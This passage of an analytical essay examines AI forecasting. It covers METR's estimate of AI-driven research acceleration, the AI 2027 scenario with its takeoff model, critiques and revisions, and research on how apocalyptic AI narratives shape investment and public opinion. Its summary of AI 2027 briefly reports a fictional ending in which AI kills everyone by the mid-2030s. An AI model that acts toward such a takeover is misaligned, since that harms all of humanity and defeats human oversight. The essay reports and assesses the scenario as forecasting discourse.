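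METR ruled out training compute as a cause of the acceleration because it did not grow faster than before. Staff, data and the chips used for experiments could still have contributed. After seeing figures on staff numbers and computing, METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which leaves only about a fifth for all other causes. This seems to conflict with Imas and Garicano, but some of the conflict may come from counting the same thing differently. If Anthropic spends a million dollars running Claude as a research assistant, an economist can count the money as an input, while METR can count the result as AI's contribution.

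New methods can also speed up progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Human researchers developed that method, and the boost from it could fade once they have found the easy improvements. Naam adds that Anthropic spent much of the period catching up with its rivals, and a company that is behind can copy what others have worked out. This would help explain why METR got only 1.4 when it included everyone's models.

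So far, AI's help and the companies' budgets have grown together, and public data can't separate their effects. If spending stops accelerating and Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old pace, the case that AI is the cause will be much stronger. If progress slows when spending growth does, Imas and Garicano were probably right.

### When the gap would start

By the end of October 2026, AI could not yet do AI research at a human level, the point from which the gap to superintelligence would be measured. At Anthropic, people still made the most important contributions, and at OpenAI, they often had to step in to keep tasks that lasted a single working day from failing. The measurements are most useful for judging how close AI is to human-level research, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report.

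thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd of Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the shape of the curve makes a large difference. Suppose Claude led 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the share rises by the same number of points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-curve, it reaches about 92% in February 2027 and then slows down. If it keeps multiplying by 26 every six months, it reaches 100% in November 2026, which hardly fits what METR found at the end of October.

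A score of 100% on this index might still not mark the starting point, because the index counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. A company that still needs its researchers to notice when Claude has chosen the wrong experiment has not yet reached human-level AI research. Naam's figures suggest that eliminating the need for this supervision could take a while, since real projects are full of unclear goals and unexpected problems that benchmarks leave out.

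The distance from human-level AI research to superintelligence is even harder to measure. Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimated it at ten years of progress at the old pace. If that is right, progress at 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would cover it in about three to eight years.

Fully automated research might make the same progress in a single year, unless a shortage of chips slowed it. METR saw no serious obstacle within the next year, but it was considering research at about twice the old pace. A company going ten times as fast would use up ideas, data and experiments much sooner.

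## AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), the best-known recent version of the claim, is a scenario that dates every step from automated coding to superintelligence. It was published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more fun to read.

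In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research at a fictional company, OpenBrain. In Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile, the United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety. In one ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s. The other ending, in which developers slow down, is more hopeful.

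AI 2027 was written one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. Preparation also included running about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and getting comments from over 100 people.

Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave readers some reason to take him seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a similar story about the years up to 2026. He correctly predicted American limits on chip exports to China and training runs costing $100 million, but also a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive.

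### From coding to superintelligence in a year

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain how the second half of the scenario could happen so quickly. They start from a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human researcher. They assume SC arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training then stops growing. For each step from SC to superintelligence, they estimate how long a fixed number of people would need without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work.

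| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Time to the next milestone without AI | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
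| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

This version of SAR is more demanding than the later one described in the first section because it requires the same 30-fold speed and numbers as SC. The gap between SIAR and SAR is twice the gap between SAR and the company's median researcher.

Without AI, people would need about 118 years to complete the three steps. In the simulation, the steps take about thirteen months because AI speeds up the work by a growing factor. During the first step, the speed-up rises from 5 times to 25 times. At a typical value of 11, four years of work take a little over four months. During the last step, it rises from 250 times to 2,000 times, and at a typical value of 700, 95 years of work take about seven weeks. The median dates are further apart than these times imply because some runs of the simulation are extremely slow.

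Most of the speed-ups are guesses. For SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that coding would become about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They guessed how much a company could gain by concentrating its chips on one team at a time, running smaller experiments and catching bugs earlier. They multiplied these guesses to get a speed-up of 5.8, and settled on 5.

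The same method gave 417 for SAR, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. They then imagined researchers who work 30 times faster but have no more chips. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the computing power would cut their speed to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for the leading companies, and to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then took off roughly half because copies share blind spots. That gave 26. A survey of five current or former employees of AI companies led them to 24, so they chose 25. Both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which makes their close agreement less impressive.

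The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gets its 19 years from SAR to SIAR by assuming that each doubling of total research effort brings the same proportional gain in ability. In its example, automating a median researcher takes ten years of work and reaching SAR takes five more, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. The step to SIAR is twice as big, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19 years. If the step from median researcher to SAR took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years from SAR to SIAR.

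The authors acknowledged that they were very uncertain. Their 80% interval for how long the last step would take without AI help runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They therefore gave at least a 10% chance that better software alone would not produce superintelligence this century, even if SC arrived exactly on time. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected the step from SAR to SIAR to take about a year, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. In December 2025 the authors added a note saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

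### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but never predicted with confidence that it would arrive then. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total reaches 50% only at the end of 2029, which is the median. This forecaster sees a 75% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

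When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander told readers that Kokotajlo's median had moved while the team was writing, and that they had kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested thinking of the story as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, concluded that governments and investors had been planning around a fantasy. He had called the scenario fiction from the start, and he was right that events were very unlikely to follow it exactly. But Kokotajlo and his coauthors had never given a high probability to the date he declared postponed, a point many readers missed.

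Newspapers went further in January 2026, after the group released a new model. The Hungarian article *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (Qubit, 2026) said in its headline that the end of the world would have to wait. Antena 3's Romanian report, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which was based on The Guardian's, mentioned that 2027 had been only the most likely date, but its headline said that the end was coming later. Both gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

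AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in coverage by The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's result at median settings, and had presented figures based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, rather than the seven years suggested by the change from 2027 to 2034. The project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported the old medians very prominently.

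### titotal's critique

The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examines the calculations in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) behind the predicted arrival date of a superhuman coder (SC).

One of the two methods extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 15 minutes in early 2025. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, as population does in von Foerster's model. The first twenty doublings, enough to get from 15 minutes to about 130 working years, take 39.5 months.

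The date when this curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder (SC) was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

METR's 11 data points were too few to show whether the curve was right, and titotal found two curves that fitted them about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months in the same year. When titotal applied the model's formula for how much AI speeds up research to past years, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. But one of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, had guessed that AI tools made only a 3–30% difference.

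AI 2027's preferred forecasting method was supposed to start from RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. The forecasters fitted a curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. But the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves, which differed a lot from the fitted ones. Lifland said the curve had "informed" their choices. He also agreed that a graph the group had shared widely did not represent the model.

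Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in their model and dropped one of their arguments, but they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. They said nobody could forecast AGI from data alone. In July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because a METR experiment found that AI slowed programmers down.

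Others defended the forecast but not its code. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but argued that flawed models can still be useful. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That defence is reasonable for a forecast presented as judgement. But titotal showed that the calculations added little independent support for that judgement, and many readers had taken the supplements as a reason to trust the story.

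### Two thirds of the predicted speed

The AI Futures Project's later check of its own predictions is better evidence than the model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the group's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is a success for the forecasters but a weak test of the curve titotal had criticized, since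 an ordinary exponential would have given a similar result over such a short period.

AI's help with research was behind schedule, mostly because the authors now thought their starting estimate had been too high. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade too harsh, since AI's help had grown a lot during 2025.

The 65% also depends on how the results are combined. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports an August 2026 regrade that put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The regrade excluded the old benchmark predictions from mid-2025, so some of the improvement may come from that change. It also lists clear misses for mid-2026: China had not merged its AI projects as in the story, and American companies were less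 secure than OpenBrain.

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace delays later events more than earlier ones. The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, takeoff would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, the authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

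The table gives the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland reported. They use "AGI" to mean TED-AI, the milestone after SAR, so the last two rows can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
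| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026 it moved its dates earlier, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again.

The August update added a simpler way to forecast Automated Coder (AC), the full automation of a company's coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their normal speed. He expected this gain to double every five months and thought AC would need a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. If programmers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff had estimated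 in April, the same calculation would put AC in September 2027.

From August, all the authors' forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible, which only some of the forecasts had assumed before.

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 came from the same update. They estimated from METR's figures that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

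They used several methods to get a new date.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's records of automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extending how much each capability point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the model's runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

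These methods are far from independent, because most of them use data on Anthropic. The last one is also sensitive to a single extra number, since the date moved later again when the authors kept only the runs in which AI's acceleration had been 1.2-fold in May. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

### Good updating or overreaction

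The authors see these changes as a normal response to evidence. They write down a detailed path, measure how fast events are moving along it, and adjust their forecast. Keeping the same date through a slow 2025 and a fast 2026 would have meant ignoring what happened.

Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, agreed with the direction of the November update but thought much of it should have come months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own acceleration, and he asked why forecasters were so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He also warned that some people were now shifting their views too far, too fast. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

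His second worry has some force. Someone who gives a 1.7-fold acceleration a 4% chance should raise that above 50% only if METR's findings were more than 24 times as likely with such an acceleration as without it. METR's range goes as low as a 1.3-fold speed-up, and AI's 80% share of that would be only about 1.24-fold. Runs of the model that match exactly 1.7 leave this possibility out.

The authors could reply that the 4% was a poor starting point because it came from a model they no longer trust. They also found that progress at its recent rate would lead to SAR by about the end of 2027. This is their better argument because it doesn't require progress to accelerate further, but it still assumes that AI research as a whole is improving as fast as the tasks METR could measure.

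Kokotajlo's median stayed fairly steady from November 2020 to January 2026, between 2027 and the end of 2030. Lifland's moved much more, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 and then back to 2035. By November 2026, both men's views were closer to those they held in April 2025 than to those they held in January 2026. If they are right now, a reader who ignored every update in between would have lost little. Such reversals are normal when the evidence is noisy, but they are a good reason not to rebuild a plan around any single update.

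Their estimate of the gap has changed much less. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected about a year between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median from full automation of coding to superintelligence was still about a year, and Lifland's was about two. The August model gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability because a company has to retrain its AI before it benefits from better algorithms. This change came from rethinking the process, since no one has yet observed a takeoff.

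### What would count against it by the end of 2027

The November forecast will have missed if no company has reached SAR by 31 December 2027. One miss wouldn't prove much, since a 60% forecast leaves a 40% chance of a miss. The absence of TED-AI by then would prove even less. A miss on SAR would be stronger evidence against the forecast if progress had also slowed towards its old rate, because METR's finding that the rate had doubled was the main reason for the revised dates.

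Records of real work could count against the scenario sooner. A typical path to the scenario's dates has an 80% coding horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, so the path's figure is 450 times as long. The tenfold allowance for researchers who already know the company's code reduces that gap to a factor of 45. If the gap is still that large in late 2027, it will be hard to believe that AI is about to run research projects alone.

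A substantial deliberate slowdown would make the forecast impossible to score, because AI 2027 assumes there won't be one. A two-week pause at one company should hardly count as substantial, while six months without large training runs at every leading company clearly would. The forecast would be easier to judge if it specified in advance how large a slowdown has to be to count.

The date could also be right and the explanation wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect software research to go about 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder (SC) and 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). If SC arrives in early 2027 but research is going only twice as fast at the end of the year, their case for a short gap between SC and superintelligence will be seriously weakened. The scenario could also prove three years early but right about the gap, if SC doesn't arrive until 2030 and superintelligence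 follows ten months later.

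## How the story shapes expectations

A forecast about AI can change how AI develops, because investors, engineers and governments read it and act on it. If enough of them act as though superintelligence is coming soon, their money and work could bring it closer. They could also spend a great deal and produce something other than superintelligence.

### From promise to requirement

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about a technology affect the people developing it. Harro van Lente helped found the field with his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology*, and in 2006 he, Mads Borup and two colleagues summarized it in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. In their view, expectations help create a technology because promises attract money and allies long before there is anything to sell. Van Lente noticed that these promises then become requirements. A laboratory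 that wins a grant by promising a result within five years has to organize its work around that result, even if the date was a guess.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim study broader visions, which they call sociotechnical imaginaries. In 2009 they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented it as a danger that a responsible government could contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a way to develop the nation. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes Jasanoff's later definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". The cosmic timeline, with machine intelligence as the next stage of history, comes close to an imaginary. The claim that superintelligence will arrive a year after human-level AI is an expectation, and someone can hold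 it while dreading the result.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that people who fear extinction and people who want to accelerate AI both treat its path as fixed, which narrows the policies anyone considers. But they analysed only one text from each camp. They also report that MIRI, which produced one of the texts, calls for an international effort to halt or strictly control AI, which would make no sense if nobody could change AI's path.

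### How a forecast can help itself come true

Suppose a company tells investors that superintelligence is five years away. Some investors believe it and buy shares, because a stake in the first superintelligence could be worth more than any ordinary business. The company spends the money on chips and hires researchers away from universities, and students who see the salaries choose AI. A rival privately expects superintelligence to take twenty years, but it starts spending too, because it could lose everything if it waits and is wrong. Journalists then see two companies spending billions and conclude that superintelligence must be close.

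That conclusion counts the same evidence more than once. If ten investors put in money because they all read the same forecast, an eleventh who follows them is still relying on only that forecast.

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that makes itself true. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their savings. The AI case is usually weaker, because the spending that the belief prompts may only speed up something that would have happened anyway.

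Moore's law is the standard example from technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for another ten years, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Many companies contribute to making a better chip, and each has to start work years in advance. A firm that builds the machines for printing finer circuits loses money if it finishes before chipmakers are ready, or after they have bought from a competitor. The expected doubling gave all these companies the same date to aim for.

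In the 1990s the semiconductor industry turned Moore's law into an official roadmap, which set out what each step of manufacturing had to achieve and by when. Targets that nobody yet knew how to reach were coloured in red, so researchers could see which problems would delay everyone and work on those. Moore called his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since any company that fell behind it would lose its customers.

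But the expectation wasn't the only thing that kept progress on schedule. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, so each step paid for the next. When shrinking them became much harder, the shared belief wasn't enough to maintain the pace. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that its doublings were taking closer to two and a half years, and the last of the international roadmaps came out the following year.

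### How far the example carries over

Spending and staffing in AI depend on expectations, much as they did in chipmaking. If Imas and Garicano are right that growing inputs explain much of the recent acceleration, investors' belief in rapid progress has already helped produce some of it.

However, superintelligence has no equivalent of the roadmap. Engineers could count the components on a chip and knew roughly how to fit in more, but nobody can list the problems left to solve before superintelligence. Suppliers therefore can't promise to solve their share by 2028.

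Japan's Fifth Generation project shows what can happen without such a list. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and converse. Britain and the United States started their own large programmes the next year, partly because they feared falling behind. The promise attracted money and alarmed rivals, as van Lente's theory would predict, but the machines fell far short of what people had expected.

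The expectation should also affect when human-level AI arrives more than it affects the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. It can bring in more people and chips before AI takes over the research, but it can't make ideas easier to find afterwards. Heavy spending beforehand could shorten the gap by leaving the first AI researchers with more chips for experiments. The spending could also lengthen the gap if companies have already bought all the chips they can afford and people have already found the easy improvements.

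People's response to a forecast can also make it wrong. If governments limit training runs because of a warning that superintelligence will follow human-level AI within six months, the gap may last six years, and the warning will look badly mistaken because governments acted on it.

### Hype that never has to deliver

Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that hype about AGI, which he calls "deep hype", lasts because its promises are too large, vague and distant for anyone to check. Its promoters present AGI as imminent when they want investment or light regulation, and as decades away when someone asks for results.

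Some of his evidence is strong. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, then the largest private funding round in history, although researchers don't agree on what AGI is. He also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns at least $100 billion in profit, which is more a contract term than a description of intelligence.

Belsunces Gonçalves draws on blog posts, interviews, testimony and company documents by well-known advocates of AGI, and he doesn't explain how he chose them. Most of his evidence that the date keeps moving comes from different people giving different dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he was still giving that date in 2023. He also places a Future of Life Institute letter from March 2023 after a Senate hearing held that May.

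A forecaster can honestly say both that AGI may be near and that it may be far off. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of arriving within three years and a 30% chance of taking more than twenty-five should tell governments to prepare now and also admit that it may be decades away. On the deep hype analysis, this person would look much like a promoter. Under it, promises of abundance, warnings of extinction, short timelines and long ones all count as hype, so it is hard to think of anything an AI executive could say about AGI that would be evidence against the analysis.

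To tell hype from sincere belief, researchers would need to know what people say in private. Belsunces Gonçalves compares AGI with the tobacco industry, which spread doubt about the dangers of smoking. Historians could prove this because internal documents showed what the companies knew. In AI, the closest equivalent so far is METR's access to Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's public report had understated its acceleration, which is some evidence against hype, though it covers only one company and one report.

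### Whether alarm is also advertising

Many people who expect a short gap want AI companies to slow down, which suggests they aren't trying to promote those companies. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. MIRI sells no AI and wants governments to stop the companies that do. By contrast, the investor Marc Andreessen, who makes money when technology companies grow, wrote in 2023 that any slowdown in AI would lead to deaths.

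The usual explanation for why AI executives warn about their own products is that a frightening product sounds powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts but replaces the hope with fear. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that warnings let executives appear as responsible guardians. His example is Worldcoin, Altman's identity and payments venture, which is marketed as infrastructure for a world transformed by AI. Altman also runs OpenAI, which may help to cause the problems that Worldcoin is meant to solve.

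This explains why an executive might encourage alarm, but not why Kokotajlo would risk his savings to do the same. Campaigners also have interests, such as donations and attention, though most could probably earn a living more easily in other ways.

Warnings about superintelligence can still promote AI development when nobody intends them to. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades giving such warnings, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it and had helped DeepMind find funding. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's warnings drew people into the field even though they were sincere. None of this shows how long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence will be, because a forecast can be right or wrong whatever the forecaster's motives.

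### The comparison with prophecy

Critics often call the story a religion. People still repeat the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod's phrase for the singularity, "the rapture for nerds", and *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics who told the Washington Post that claims of extinction from AI "sound closer to a religion than research".

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. In those texts, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect God to replace it soon, and look forward to perfect new bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil replace God with evolution and technological progress, and resurrected bodies with minds copied into machines. Geraci also suggested that such promises helped robotics researchers win prestige and funding, much as the sociologists of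 expectations would predict.

The anthropologist Beth Singler later did fieldwork among transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligence, and found despair as well as hope. The table extends Geraci's comparison to AI 2027.

| Apocalyptic religion | Moravec and Kurzweil | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The end is near | Within decades | Within years |
| A higher power guarantees it | Evolution and accelerating returns | Nothing does, and people can slow it down |
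| Believers get new bodies | Minds move into machines | Not part of the argument |
| The world is saved or destroyed | Mostly saved | One hopeful ending, one in which everyone dies |

Kurzweil fits the pattern well. AI 2027 fits only parts of it, because its authors published probabilities, graded their own predictions and moved their dates both earlier and later, which prophets rarely do.

A forecast can match a religious story of apocalypse perfectly and still be true. In H. G. Wells's apocalyptic 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities and the survivors build a peaceful world state. Atomic bombs were first used 31 years later, but no world state followed, so the story's religious shape was no guide to which part would come true. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, so it may have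 helped a little to bring the bomb about.

The resemblance is still a reason for some caution. People have always found stories about the end of the world gripping, so such a story can spread widely on weak evidence. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) points out that people have been announcing an imminent AI revolution for seventy years, often in apocalyptic tones. This makes the number of believers weaker evidence for the claim, but it has no bearing on METR's data.

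### What experiments find when people read the story

Critics of the extinction warnings have long said that they distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

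The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, there was one sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Ratings of how much those harms would matter were 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it didn't appear again in the larger third experiment.

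This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge. But the participants saw a few headlines once and answered straight away. They could worry about extinction and bias at the same time, whereas newspaper editors and parliamentary committees have to choose among topics every week and may not have room for both.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing whether the story's short timeline affects people. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults either to read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that read no such forecast. Each forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but the earlier dates generally caused no more worry than the later ones. None of the forecasts increased support for a universal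 basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable. That explanation is plausible, but the forecasts' effects may not really differ, since one effect can reach statistical significance while a similar one just misses it. All the forecasts were about when jobs would disappear. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, in which some people read that it will last less than a year and others that it will last thirty.

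Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They attribute the failure of extinction warnings to people's reluctance to think about death and to "exponential growth bias", the tendency to underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. If they are right, the steep curves that impress AI researchers may have little effect on most other people. Several members of the team work for organizations that run campaigns, so an independent test would be useful.

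Experts may be just as hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with experience in machine learning read short arguments about the risks of AI, and their views barely changed.

The idea of superintelligence has spread well beyond specialists. In a Swedish poll, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 33.9% of respondents believed that uncontrollable superintelligent AI would emerge. The poll gives expected dates only for people who thought a development would happen, so its timelines make the public look more convinced than it is. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that most knew little about AI but were pessimistic about what it would do to jobs.

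### Careers, savings and degrees

People who believe that superintelligence is a few years away might skip a long degree or stop saving for retirement. Surveys have begun to show AI affecting such decisions, but mainly because people worry about jobs.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Worker survey* (2026) uses answers from a national panel of about 1,300 household heads in the United States. The share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later, and from none to 14% among workers with doctorates. The worried workers were more likely than others to expect to save *less*, although economists usually expect worried people to save more as a precaution.

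Someone who believed in imminent superintelligence might also save less, expecting that money will soon be worthless or everyone will soon be rich. A simpler explanation is that many of the worried workers were already short of money. Among workers struggling to afford what they had bought the year before, those who also feared AI were twice as likely to expect to save less. The survey can't show that fear of AI, let alone a forecast of superintelligence, changed anyone's saving.

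The evidence on students is contradictory. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, a survey from October 2025, 16% of American college students said they had already changed their field of study because of AI. The poll used volunteers from an online panel and didn't establish which way the students had moved. *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that computer science enrolment fell 8% between 2024 and 2025, but that engineering and business, whose graduates also do work that AI may be able to do, gained students. Total enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher than in 2017.

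Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on a Goldman Sachs analysis, says instead that students are quietly leaving the most exposed subjects. Part of the disagreement may come from the period studied. Most of the years since 2017 came before ChatGPT, so growth over that period is weak evidence of how students have reacted to AI. EIG found that more exposed degrees tended to do slightly worse from 2024 to 2025, but the pattern was too weak to rule out chance.

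Experiments could settle some of this. *Adapting to AI*, a trial registered for 2026, will tell some undergraduates at a large state university how AI has changed various occupations, then use university records to track what they study. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* and, in China, *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* will test how similar information affects what people say they want to study. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* also records whether participants sign up to learn new skills, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

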